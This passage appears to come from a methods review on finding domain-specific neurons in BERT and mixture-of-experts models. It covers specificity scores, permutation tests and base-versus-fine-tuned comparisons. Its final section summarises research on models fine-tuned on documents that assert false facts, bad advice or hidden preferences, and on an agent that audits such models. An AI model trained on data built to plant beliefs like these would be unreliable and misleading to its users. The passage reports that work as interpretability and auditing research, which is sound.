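which is the size of the standardised mean difference. Keeping the largest sums therefore favours the dimensions that differ most between the domains. A negative threshold would let some dimensions through, but this step would then pick the least invariant of them. A program that skipped the sign condition and only ranked the dimensions would select the most domain-specific ones in the layer.

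Yan and colleagues must have computed something else, or used a threshold below zero, because they report that removing their selected dimensions harms the model more than removing random ones. Their appendix compares different layers and different proportions of dimensions to keep, from 3% to 10%, but gives neither a value for $\tau$ nor another formula. The code they link to should show which statistics they used. They may have compared each dimension with the others in its layer, separately in each domain. A dimension could then be well above average in both domains, and the rule would select dimensions with unusually large positive or negative values everywhere. This is a guess, and until someone checks it, their results are weak evidence about domain-general units of any kind.

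### Mutual information between neuron and domain

Mutual information measures how much a neuron's value reveals about the domain of the input. The values are first sorted into bins. If $p(i,d)$ is the probability that an input comes from domain $d$ and puts the neuron in bin $i$, then

$$\text{MI}_j = \sum_{i}\sum_{d} p(i,d)\,\log_2\frac{p(i,d)}{p(i)\,p(d)}$$

When the neuron behaves identically in every domain, $p(i,d)$ equals $p(i)\,p(d)$, so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero. With two bins, firing and not firing, and equally large domains, A scores 0 bits, B 0.50 and C 0.01. Mutual information gives C a low score without a filter, because a neuron that almost never fires provides little information about the domain of most inputs.

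With finer bins, it can also detect differences that do not appear in the mean, such as a neuron that is steady in one domain and erratic in another. However, it counts any dependence on the domain, so the neuron that fires on everything except music scores 0.47 bits, almost the same as B. Estimates from small samples also come out too high. With ten bins and 400 inputs across four domains, a neuron unrelated to the domain would score about 0.05 bits on average, five times C's true value.

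Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus-Aligned Neuron Efficient Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Machine Translation*, use this score to choose which neurons to train when they fine-tune a model on several domains, such as law, medicine and film subtitles. They measure each neuron's importance to the translation as the absolute value of its activation multiplied by the gradient of the loss. Then they bin the importance values, calculate the mutual information between the binned values and the domain, and train the 1% of neurons with the highest scores. They call these neurons "consensus-aligned" and describe them as relevant to translation in all domains.

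That description does not fit the score. High mutual information means that a neuron's importance changes with the domain. A neuron that matters equally in law, medicine and subtitles scores zero, so the method leaves it out. The selection rule also requires a neuron's lowest score over all domains to reach a threshold, but the formula sums over domains and gives each neuron a single score. Jiang and colleagues may have intended a separate score for each domain, based on how well the neuron distinguishes it from the rest, but a neuron that is equally important everywhere would still score zero each time. They report better translation on unseen domains after training only the selected neurons, but that result is not evidence for favouring domain-general neurons.

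### Contribution scores

The contribution score of Zhou and colleagues multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector. Raw activation alone is a poor basis for comparing neurons, because it depends on how the weights are scaled. In a gated block, doubling a neuron's second set of input weights and halving its output vector doubles its activation, but changes neither its contribution score nor what the model does.

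A neuron's output vector is the same in every domain, so its length cancels when the neuron's contribution in one domain is divided by its contribution in another. The length affects how important a neuron looks but not how specific it looks. The score combines tokens by summing squares, so rare large values count heavily. If two neurons have output vectors of equal length, one with a value of 1 on 100 tokens gets the same score as one with a value of 10 on a single token. An apparent preference for a domain could therefore come from very few tokens.

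A contribution score describes a neuron in one domain, so measuring specificity also requires comparing the neuron across domains. Tang and colleagues tried a simpler rule without this comparison, assigning a neuron to a language if it fired on more than 95% of that language's tokens. A neuron that fires constantly in every language satisfies this rule for all of them, and switching off the selected neurons produced no clear pattern of damage to particular languages.

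Zhou and colleagues check which neurons are selected for only one kind of text. When they selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each of nine groups of text, an average of 28% to 40% of a group's neurons, depending on the model, were selected for no other group. Whether a neuron counts as exclusive depends on the cutoff. One that just makes the top 6.25% for mathematics and just misses it for medicine counts as exclusive to mathematics, even if it contributes almost equally to both. Applying the entropy formula to the contributions would avoid this sharp boundary, provided each domain had the same amount of text.

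### Which score for which question

Entropy, combined with a minimum firing rate or number of firings, works best for finding neurons that respond mainly to one training domain, because it separates neurons that fire in one domain from those that fire in all but one. Low variance is the simpler choice for finding domain-general neurons, again with a minimum rate to exclude silent neurons. A standardised difference is useful when there are only two domains to compare, or when the results depend too much on the cutoff for firing.

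Mutual information measures more broadly whether a neuron's behaviour depends on the domain at all, so it is suitable for finding neurons that stop activating in one domain, which entropy tends to miss. A contribution score shows which neurons supply most of a block's output in a given domain. When applied to activations, none of these scores measures attribution, which requires gradients or direct intervention.

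In a study like that of Yang and colleagues, there is little reason to rely on one score. Entropy, variance and the two-bin version of mutual information all come from the same table of activation rates, so reporting all three takes almost no extra work. It also separates neurons like B, which stand out on all three scores, from neurons like C, which stand out only on entropy.

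## Checking that the score measures domain and not something else

A neuron can get a high specificity score by chance, or because it responds to something that happens to differ between the sampled domains, such as review length. The recorded activations are enough to catch most of these false positives.

### Sampling error

A neuron's activation rate on a sample of reviews is an estimate of its true rate. With a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent reviews, the standard error of the estimate is

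$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A firing rate of 0.5 measured on 500 reviews has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. A neuron with that true rate in all four domains would typically show a gap of four or five points between its highest and lowest measured rates by chance. Selecting the neurons with the largest gaps makes this problem worse. If all 36,864 neurons in BERT-base had a true rate of 0.5 in every domain and fired independently of one another, the largest gap would still be about 15 points.

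The formula understates the error for counts over tokens, because tokens from the same review tend to behave alike. Drawing whole reviews at random with replacement, and recomputing the rates each time, gives a more accurate estimate. Zhou and colleagues resampled whole documents in this way 200 times to put error bars on their routing statistics.

A permutation test shows whether a neuron's score is higher than chance would produce. The researcher keeps the activations, shuffles the domain labels among the reviews, and recomputes the score. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

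$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with a score at least as extreme as the real one}}{B+1}$$

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this formula because adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any number of shuffles. With 100 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

Testing every neuron separately also produces false positives. Even if no neuron had any real preference, a test at the 5% level would flag about 1,840 of the 36,864. In a 2009 study, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the analyses did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, named after that study, repeats the demonstration with a BERT whose weights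 are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in its activations correlated significantly with sentiment.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. For BERT-base the threshold is about 1.4 in a million, so the permutation test would need at least 737,279 shuffles per neuron. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits the expected proportion of false discoveries among the neurons selected. With 1,000 shuffles and a 5% limit, however, it selects either no neurons or at least 737.

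It takes less computation to record only the highest score of any neuron in each shuffle. If a neuron's real score exceeds 95% of these maxima, it passes a test that accounts for the search across all neurons, and 1,000 shuffles are enough. With entropy, where a low value means high specificity, the researcher records the lowest score instead. The minimum number of firings must then apply within each shuffle, because a neuron that fired only once would otherwise have zero entropy every time.

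A cutoff on the size of the difference is still necessary. With 5,400 reviews per domain, a gap of about two percentage points between rates near 0.5 is significant in a single test, and most neurons may well differ by that much.

Passing a permutation test also doesn't show that training produced the preference. In a second experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares pretrained BERT with 100 randomly reinitialised copies. Probes (simple classifiers) trained to predict sentiment from any layer of the pretrained model did much better than guessing, but they weren't distinguishable from probes trained on the random copies at any layer. Words carry sentiment, and some of that information survives a pass through random weights. Music and beauty reviews also use different words, so even an untrained BERT should contain neurons that fire at different rates on the two.

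### Comparing a discovery half with a validation half

Neurons selected for extreme scores usually have less extreme scores on new text, because the selection favours neurons whose scores chance made more extreme. A researcher can avoid this bias by selecting neurons on one half of the reviews, the discovery half, and reporting their scores on the other, the validation half. A researcher can also select neurons separately on each half and count how many appear in both sets.

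Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, looked in BERT, without fine-tuning it, for neurons that distinguish AI-written from human text. They counted each of the 9,216 dimensions of the CLS hidden states across all 12 layers as a neuron. To test whether their selection was stable, they repeated it 15 times. Each time, a probe with a penalty on the number of neurons it used selected about 50 to 90. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of neurons selected in both by the number selected in either. This ratio averaged between 0.67 and 0.76, depending on which AI system had written the texts, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 for random sets.

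These numbers overstate the stability somewhat. The runs were folds of a cross-validation, each trained on four-fifths of the data, so any two shared about three-quarters or more of their training texts. Blicharz and Grunwald also chose the strength of the penalty partly to maximise this agreement. Comparing two halves of the data that share no texts is a stricter test.

### The overlap experiment on mixture-of-experts models

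Zhou and colleagues ran such a test on six mixture-of-experts models. In one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer has 128 experts of 768 neurons, and the router picks eight experts for each token. The contribution score described earlier, which they call Routing-Aware Magnitude Profiling (RAMP), includes the router's weight for the neuron's expert, so tokens not routed to that expert add nothing to the neuron's score. A neuron can therefore score highly because it responds strongly to each token or because its expert receives many tokens. If the neuron's response is the same each time, its score doubles when its expert receives four times as many tokens.

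They used nine groups of text. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of free-text tasks and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had free text only. They randomly split each group's 128 documents into 64 for discovery and 64 for validation. In every layer, they selected the neurons with the highest RAMP scores for each half of each group. The overlap between two sets is the proportion of neurons in one that also appear in the other.

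With 6.25% of neurons selected, the sets for two halves of the same group overlapped by 58–74%, depending on the model. Sets for different groups overlapped by only 15–24%, and random sets would overlap by about 6%. The table shows this result and four control variants.

| Comparison at 6.25% selection | Two halves of one group | Two different groups |
|---|---|---|
| All nine groups | 58–74% | 15–24% |
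| Free-text groups only | 57–74% | 14–21% |
| Multiple-choice groups only | 59–75% | 17–25% |
| Only tokens that occur in every group | 72–86% | 29–48% |
| Score adjusted for tokens sent to each expert | 49–64% | 16–27% |

The 6% baseline is too low for comparing the two halves. The top tenth of experts held 42–74% of the selected neurons, and if both halves draw on the same experts, their sets will overlap by more than 6% on average even if the neurons within each expert are chosen at random. Suppose a layer has two experts of 100 neurons each, and each half selects 20 neurons. If the neurons are drawn at random from all 200, the expected overlap is 10%, but if both halves draw all 20 from the same expert, it is 20%.

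Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated a count-preserving baseline, which fixes the number of neurons that each expert contributes to each half and assumes a random choice within the expert:

$$\text{baseline overlap} = \frac{m_1 n_1 + m_2 n_2 + \dots + m_E n_E}{kN}$$

Here $m_1$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of neurons that the first expert contributes in the discovery and validation halves, and so on for all $E$ experts. $N$ is the number of neurons in each expert, and $k$ is the number selected in the layer. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the baseline was 38% and the observed overlap was 66%. In Qwen1.5, the oldest model, they were 18% and 58%. The observed overlap was higher than the baseline in every layer and every text group, so the halves agree on individual neurons as well as on experts. BERT has no experts, but its domain-specific neurons may be concentrated in a few layers. A study that ranks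 neurons across all its layers at once therefore needs the same correction, with layers in place of experts.

Routing could also explain the low overlap between groups, if the router sends medicine and code to different experts. If routing were the only cause, the neurons within each expert would have the same order of importance for every group, and the number two groups shared in that expert would equal the smaller of their two counts. Zhou and colleagues calculated that different groups would then overlap by 29–49%, between 1.6 and 3.2 times the observed figure, depending on the model. When they adjusted each neuron's score for the number of tokens its expert received, the gap between same-group and different-group overlap shrank from 43–51 percentage points to 27–40. Routing therefore accounts for part of the difference between groups, but the neurons within the experts also respond differently.

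On the discovery half, between 10% and 24% of all neurons scored at least twice as high for their top group as for any other. On the validation half, 75–85% of these neurons had the same top group, so even with a strong preference, up to a quarter changed their top group on new text.

The experiment's main weakness is that both halves of a group come from the same datasets. The free-text mathematics group, for example, mixes three collections of problems, and each collection can appear in both halves. Some of the agreement between the halves may therefore come from how the problems in a collection are worded or laid out. Selecting neurons on one collection and validating them on another would be a better test of a preference for mathematics. For product reviews, the equivalent would be to use music reviews from two different websites.

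### Length, labels and vocabulary

A split into halves can't detect a confound, because a neuron that responds to long reviews does so in both halves.

Text length affects the score most when activations are counted over all tokens. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that activate only in the first few positions of a text, whatever its content. Suppose such a neuron fires on the first ten tokens of every review. Its activation rate is 10% in a domain where reviews have 100 tokens and 2.5% in one where they have 400, so it looks specific to the domain with short reviews. Cutting every review to the same number of tokens removes this effect. The paper identifies positional neurons by the mutual information between firing and token position, and researchers can use the same calculation to exclude them before scoring. CLS is always in the first position, but its activations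 may still depend on how much text follows, so studies that record only at CLS should match lengths too.

The simplest check for sentiment is a restricted permutation test, in which researchers shuffle domain labels only among reviews with the same sentiment. Every shuffled dataset then keeps the original imbalance in sentiment between domains. A neuron that responds only to positive reviews therefore scores as highly after shuffling as before, so the test correctly gives no evidence that it is domain-specific. Shuffling labels only among reviews of similar length controls for length in the same way.

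Vocabulary is harder to classify as a confound, because subjects differ partly in their words. A neuron that detects "guitar" is more active on music reviews, but if most domain-specific neurons detected single words, they would show little about how the model processes a whole domain. Zhou and colleagues tested this by recomputing their scores using only tokens that occur in all nine groups, in both halves. Six to eleven distinct tokens remained, making up 9–16% of all positions. Different groups now shared more neurons, up to 48% in one model, so differences in vocabulary had caused part of the separation. But the gap between same-group and different-group overlap kept 74–91% of its original size.

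The neurons behind the remaining gap can't be simple detectors of one token, since the tokens are the same in every group. They may still depend on vocabulary, because attention brings in information from neighbouring words, such as the medical words around a comma in a medical text.

### Task format

Changing the form of a question can change which neurons are active almost as much as changing its subject. As noted earlier, the neurons active for multiple-choice and free-text groups of questions with the same content overlapped by only 35% on average, compared with more than 60% for two halves of one group.

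Subject had an even larger effect. Different groups in the same format overlapped by an average of about 15% for free text and 21% for multiple choice, calculated from the figures Zhou and colleagues report. These averages partly reflect language, since the two Chinese groups share a language that the other groups mostly don't use. In the OLMoE model, the Chinese groups overlapped by 61% at the 6.25% rate, more than any other pair.

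This result is a serious problem for studies that take each domain from a dataset with its own format. If the medical texts are multiple-choice questions and the mathematical texts are worked solutions, a neuron that responds to lists of answer options will look specific to medicine. No later analysis can separate the two explanations, because every medical text includes answer options. Researchers need at least two subjects in each format, and preferably every subject in every format, so that they can require a neuron to prefer the same subject across formats. The two format-restricted rows of the table show that a large difference between subjects remains when the format is fixed, so the Amazon design, with one task and one set of labels, can find real domain differences.

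### Neurons that carry several unrelated features

A neuron may respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction, meaning a pattern of activity over many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly, so each neuron takes part in many features. The overlap causes little interference as long as few features are present at once.

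A neuron that responds to several unrelated things can look domain-general when it is not. Suppose a neuron fires at mentions of guitars in music reviews, perfume in beauty reviews, engine noise in automotive reviews and birthdays in gift-card reviews, and each occurs in 30% of the reviews in its domain. The neuron's activation rate is 0.30 in every domain, so it counts as perfectly general by both entropy and variance, although each thing it detects is specific to one domain. The score can also miss a domain-specific feature. A feature for music, for example, could be spread so thinly over 200 neurons that none of them passes the cutoff. Reading the reviews that activate a neuron most strongly in each domain will often expose the first error, but not the second.

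A sparse autoencoder is a tool for recovering the features. It is a second network, trained to rewrite the activations $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$a \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the use of many features at once, so most $f_i$ are zero. Researchers can then calculate activation rates and entropy for features instead of neurons.

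Sparse autoencoder features are better than neurons for finding out what a model represents about a domain, particularly when the highest-scoring neurons respond to unrelated kinds of text. For a claim about pruning, neurons are the better unit, because a developer can delete a neuron's weights, whereas a feature has no weights of its own in the model. Sparse autoencoders need the same checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that earlier researchers found apparently interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

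### The pitfalls of ranking neurons

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) examines a common way of validating a set of neurons. A researcher trains a probe to predict a property, such as a verb's tense, from a model's hidden state. The researcher then ranks the hidden dimensions by the probe's weights and reports how accurately the same probe predicts the property from the top-ranked dimensions alone.

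Their first objection is that this accuracy depends on both the quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe. They paired two kinds of probe with seven rankings, including a random one and reversed ones that put the least useful dimensions first, for 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer, mainly in multilingual BERT. In nearly half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random one, which beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, one probe with a random or even reversed ranking did better than the other probe with its own best ranking. Part of one probe's accuracy came from memorising individual words.

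Their second objection is that a model may encode information without using it. To test this, they changed the top-ranked dimensions and checked whether the model's predicted word changed as intended, for example from "sleeps" to "slept". A simple ranking by differences between mean activations usually did worse than the other rankings in probe tests, but it was the best at finding dimensions that changed the model's predictions. So the dimensions that help a probe most are not always the ones the model relies on.

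Domain-specificity scores need no probe, so they usually avoid the first problem. It returns if someone trains a classifier to predict the domain from the selected neurons and cites its accuracy as proof that they are domain-specific, because random neurons can also do well on such a test. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from 100 dimensions of BERT. Accuracy was 95–98% with carefully chosen dimensions and 92% with random ones. The second problem applies fully to these scores, because activation rates show only what a neuron responds to.

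Later researchers have answered the first objection better than the second. Sajjad and colleagues repeat the advice to evaluate a ranking with a different kind of method from the one that produced it. Fan and colleagues propose using agreement between methods instead of accuracy, arguing that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative. They report that the best methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but in their part-of-speech test on BERT, the method that agreed most with the others had an average overlap with them of only 0.27 (neurons in both sets divided by neurons in either). Agreement is also weak evidence when methods share a flaw. For example, if one domain has more positive reviews, entropy, variance and mutual information may all select the same sentiment neurons.

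Blicharz and Grunwald address the second objection by copying the values of their selected dimensions from AI-written texts into human-written ones. This changed how a probe classified 1–8% of the human-written texts, at least ten times as many as when they copied random dimensions. But they had trained the probe themselves, so the result shows that the probe uses the selected dimensions, not that BERT does. For a fine-tuned sentiment model, the relevant output is the model's own prediction. Zhou and colleagues did test their neurons against the models' own answers, by switching the neurons off.

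### A checklist for a study of domain-specific neurons

1. Give every domain the same task format, mix of labels and distribution of text lengths.
2. Fix the score, its cutoff and the minimum number of firings before looking at the results.
3. Shuffle domain labels within each sentiment class, and correct for the number of neurons tested.
4. Select neurons on one half of the texts and report their scores on the other, ideally from a different source.
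5. Compare any overlap with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer or expert.
6. Repeat the scoring on words that occur in every domain.
7. Read the texts that most strongly activate the selected neurons, including the domain-general ones.
8. Test an equal number of random neurons alongside the selected ones, and describe neurons as "used" only if changing them alters the model's own predictions.

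## Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model

BERT may have domain-specific neurons before fine-tuning begins. Its pretraining text covers many subjects, and a model can predict a hidden word more easily if it represents the subject of the surrounding text. A score computed only on the fine-tuned model can't separate the specificity created by fine-tuning from what was already there.

The comparison with the base model matters most for Yang and colleagues' suggestion that domain-specific neurons reflect learning variance, the variation between training runs. If a neuron was already domain-specific in the base model, every fine-tuning run from that model starts with it, so variation between those runs can't explain it. Inherited neurons could still lower accuracy on unseen domains, because the new output layer may come to rely on them.

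### The before-and-after design

The researcher runs the same reviews through both models, records the same neurons at the same token positions, and computes the same score. The neurons are easy to match because fine-tuning adjusts the weights in place, so the 500th neuron of the sixth block in the fine-tuned model is a modified version of the same neuron in the base model. Neurons in two separately pretrained models don't correspond in this way.

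For two domains A and B, the change in neuron $j$'s preference is

$$C_j = \left(p^{\text{tuned}}_{j,A} - p^{\text{tuned}}_{j,B}\right) - \left(p^{\text{base}}_{j,A} - p^{\text{base}}_{j,B}\right)$$

where each $p$ is an activation rate. Here are three invented neurons, with music as domain A and beauty products as domain B.

| Neuron | Base model: music, beauty | Fine-tuned model: music, beauty | Gap before and after | Change |
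|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.62, 0.08 | 0.64, 0.09 | 0.54, 0.55 | +0.01 |
| E | 0.30, 0.28 | 0.64, 0.09 | 0.02, 0.55 | +0.53 |
| F | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.64, 0.09 | 0.80, 0.55 | −0.25 |

The three neurons have identical rates in the fine-tuned model, so entropy, variance and mutual information don't distinguish them. Fine-tuning on music reviews hardly changed neuron D, although its final rates make it look like a product of that training. Only E acquired its preference during fine-tuning, and F lost part of the preference it had. Without counts from the base model, we can't tell whether the domain-specific neurons that Yang and colleagues found are like D, E or F.

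With more than two domains, the researcher can subtract the neuron's rate in the base model from its rate in the fine-tuned model for each domain, then take the variance of these differences. The variance is zero when fine-tuning changes the neuron's rate by the same amount in every domain.

A change combines four estimated rates, so it is noisier than any one of them. With 500 reviews per domain, the standard error of D's change would be about 3.5 percentage points if the four errors were independent. It should be smaller in practice because both models process the same reviews, so some of the error cancels. Zhou and colleagues measured this kind of noise in OLMoE, one of the mixture-of-experts models they studied. They compared neurons' shares of their layer's total contribution on two separate sets of documents, for 240 pairs of successive checkpoints (copies of the model saved during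 training), each in one domain and layer. The typical rank correlation between the two sets was about 0.85 at a single checkpoint but only 0.58 for the change from one checkpoint to the next. Splitting the data into a discovery half and a validation half is therefore even more important when studying changes.

### Changes that have nothing to do with domain

Fine-tuning can shift a neuron's overall activity, and with a fixed firing threshold, that shift can make the neuron look more domain-specific. The first neuron in the earlier threshold example has mean inputs of −3 in domain A and −2 in domain B. If these are its values in the base model, it fires on 0.1% and 2% of reviews with a threshold of 0. If fine-tuning then raises every input by 2.5, the means become −0.5 and 0.5, and the rates become 31% and 69%. The gap between the rates grows from 2 percentage points to 38, although the difference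 between the means stays at 1. A standardised difference between means would correctly show no change. Activation rates would also show no change if each model had its own threshold, set at the same percentile of the neuron's values in that model across all domains combined.

Another problem is that fine-tuning gives the CLS position a new function, sentiment classification, which alone can change a neuron's activity there. Counting activations over all tokens as well would show whether the change is confined to CLS.

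Unequal sentiment labels also cause more trouble when comparing the two models than when studying one. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, tested five language tasks and found that fine-tuning improves classification by moving examples with different labels further apart, while largely preserving the original spatial arrangement of the data. A neuron that responded weakly to praise in the base model may therefore respond strongly to it after fine-tuning. If gift-card reviews are more often positive than beauty reviews, the neuron's gap between the two domains will grow, and this stronger response to sentiment will be mistaken for new domain-specificity.

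### A control with different training reviews

Even a real change in a neuron's preference might come from learning the sentiment task itself rather than from training on those particular domains. A control model can separate these two causes, but shuffling the category names won't create one. Ordinary fine-tuning gives the model each review's text and sentiment label but not its category name, so shuffling the names would produce the same model.

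The control has to change which reviews the model trains on. For example, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of BERT on music reviews and another on the same number of reviews from many categories, with the same mix of labels. If a neuron's preference for music grows equally in both copies, the growth is not specific to training on music reviews. If it grows only in the music-trained copy, the music reviews probably caused it.

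Shuffling is useful when it determines which reviews each copy of the model trains on. The researcher combines music and beauty reviews, splits them randomly in half, and fine-tunes one copy on each half. Both halves have the same mixture of subjects, so any difference between the copies comes from chance. The researcher should attribute a difference between a music-trained copy and a beauty-trained copy to the domains only if it is larger than this chance difference. Each comparison needs several random seeds, because McCoy and colleagues found that BERT models trained on the same data can behave very differently.

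### Where fine-tuning changes BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) give early evidence on what BERT keeps from pretraining. They fine-tuned BERT-base separately for natural language inference, answering questions about a passage, and dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical links between words. To compare each fine-tuned model with the base model, they took 5,000 tokens and computed the similarity of every pair in a given layer of both models. The correlation between the two sets of similarities is 1 if the tokens have the same arrangement in both models.

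On sentences from Wikipedia, most of the change was in the top layers. The inference model's second-to-last layer still had a score of 0.84. The question-answering model stayed close to the base model up to the seventh of its 12 layers, whereas the parsing model diverged at the fourth or fifth. The inference model lost little accuracy when Merchant and colleagues froze its lower layers during fine-tuning, unless they also froze the last two. If fine-tuning for sentiment has similar effects to fine-tuning for inference, most domain-specific neurons in BERT's early blocks come from the base model. New ones are more likely to be in the last block, which is the one named in the caption of Yang and colleagues' main figure.

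Merchant and colleagues then found that fine-tuning changed representations much more on text from the fine-tuning dataset than on Wikipedia sentences, where the fine-tuned models still behaved more like the base model. This would be consistent with fine-tuning giving neurons new responses only to the training domains.

The evidence for that process is thin, though. The question-answering dataset takes its passages from Wikipedia, so in that case the two kinds of input differ mainly in form (a question with a passage versus a plain sentence). The experiment also compares training text with other text, whereas Yang and colleagues compared training domains with one another. The method also can't detect changes in individual neurons. If fine-tuning rotated all the vectors in a layer together, every dimension could change while the similarities between tokens, and therefore the score, stayed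 the same.

### Tracking neurons through training

Zhou and colleagues used released intermediate checkpoints from three families of mixture-of-experts models to follow individual neurons through training. The OLMoE checkpoints cover pretraining and the later stages, the OpenMoE checkpoints cover pretraining, and the Instella checkpoints cover mainly the later stages. The researchers ran the same documents, from eleven groups such as medicine, law and code, through every checkpoint. For each group and layer, they ranked the neurons by RAMP contribution score and calculated the rank correlation between checkpoints.

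| Interval | OLMoE | OpenMoE | Instella |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last pretraining checkpoint | 0.337 | 0.450 | – |
| Base model to supervised fine-tuning | 0.9715 | – | 0.8531 |
| Each later stage | above 0.99 | – | above 0.99 |

Supervised fine-tuning here means training on examples of good responses. The first row gives averages over groups and layers, and the other rows give medians. This difference hardly matters, since the averages for supervised fine-tuning are 0.970 and 0.849.

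The importance of individual neurons therefore changed greatly during pretraining and much less afterwards. Part of the difference comes from the length of the intervals, since the OLMoE pretraining checkpoints run from 20 billion to about 5 trillion tokens. In Instella, however, supervised fine-tuning changed the rankings more than either of the two preceding stages, which had average correlations of 0.917 and 0.930.

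The rank correlation can also stay high when many neurons change. Giving 1% of the neurons in a layer random new ranks lowers the expected correlation by only about 0.01. Each OLMoE layer has 65,536 neurons in its experts, so a correlation of 0.9715 could mean that about 1,900 of them moved to random ranks while the rest kept their order, or equally that all of them moved slightly. Tang and colleagues define language-specific neurons as 1% of the total, so a change on that scale could replace the whole set.

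The correlations also describe how important neurons are within one group of texts, not whether they are more important for that group than for others. To compare groups, Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each group at every checkpoint. After 20 billion tokens, about 0.4% of OLMoE's pretraining, two samples from the same group already shared 70.53% of their selected neurons, while samples from different groups shared 20.80%. The difference stayed between 48 and 52 percentage points at every later OLMoE checkpoint, including those after fine-tuning.

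So OLMoE had domain-specific sets of neurons almost from the start, and later training changed which neurons were in each set far more than it changed how distinct the sets were. This makes it plausible that BERT's base model also has neurons that prefer one product category. It is weaker evidence that fine-tuning on product reviews adds no such neurons, because the OLMoE and Instella stages were general post-training, meant to turn a text predictor into an assistant, not training on a few narrow domains. The models are also much larger than BERT, which has no experts.

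Between successive OLMoE pretraining checkpoints, the median correlation was 0.939 for neurons and 0.990 for whole experts, with each expert scored by the sum of its neurons' contributions. Tracking only experts would therefore have missed some of the change. Comparing BERT's whole feed-forward blocks before and after fine-tuning could likewise miss changes inside them.

### H-neurons in the base model

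Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, traced a different kind of neuron back to pretraining. These hallucination-associated neurons, or H-neurons, are ones whose contributions predict that a model's answer is false. In each of six instruction-tuned models, they trained a classifier with a penalty on the number of neurons it used, and it selected fewer than one in a thousand. They then applied these classifiers, without retraining, to the corresponding base models.

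A base model's activations can have a different overall level from the fine-tuned model's, so the classifiers' cutoffs between true and false may no longer apply. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring how often the classifiers score a false answer higher than a correct one, which needs no cutoff. All six base models exceeded the 50% expected from guessing on all three question sets, and the Mistral models exceeded 86% on general-knowledge questions.

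Gao and colleagues also measured how far instruction tuning had turned each neuron's weights from their original direction, and ranked all neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). Randomly chosen neurons would have an average rank of 0.5. H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, so they were among the least changed. For the Gemma and Llama models, the researchers report only that the averages were above 0.58, which is a much weaker tendency. The measure also leaves out the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron is active.

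Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons originate in pretraining. The transfer result supports this, but they compare it with guessing and not with classifiers built on random neurons, which had already reached 56–68% accuracy on the general-knowledge questions in the tuned models. H-neurons are also selected for their association with errors rather than a domain, so they are at most an example of specialised neurons that survive fine-tuning. However, the method is easy to adapt to domains. A researcher could train a classifier to recognise music reviews from a few neurons in fine-tuned BERT, then apply it unchanged to the base model.

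### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning can leave much stronger traces in a model's activations than general post-training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studied 33 fine-tuned models built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most were trained on documents that presented a false claim as fact, such as wrong advice on baking cakes. Others were trained on bad medical or financial advice, a word-guessing game, or number sequences that give the model a preference for cats.

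For each fine-tuned model, they ran 10,000 samples of ordinary text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through both it and the base model. They subtracted the base model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across samples at each of the first five tokens. When they translated these averages into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words at the most informative position were relevant to the fine-tuning data. Adding the averaged difference to the model's activations during generation made it produce text similar to that data.

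An AI agent then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. When it had the activation differences and could ask the models five questions, it identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the differences did so in 39% of cases, with 50 questions. Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind, which is a good reason not to generalise from OLMoE and Instella to a model trained on a few domains.

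This trace differs from domain-specificity because it appears even on text unrelated to the training domain. If the shift is equal in two domains, it doesn't change the difference between their mean activations, but it can still change the gap between their firing rates, as in the threshold example. The trace is also a direction across the whole hidden state, so it may involve many neurons, each only slightly.

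The trace affects predictions. In three models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activations with the base model's, but only along the direction of the average difference between them. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, two became better. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but replacing activations along control directions had a similar effect. So in two of the three models, fine-tuning had added a shift that helped on the fine-tuning domain and hurt on ordinary text. Yang and colleagues propose a similar trade-off, but they attribute it to neurons that respond differently to different domains, whereas this shift is present on all text.

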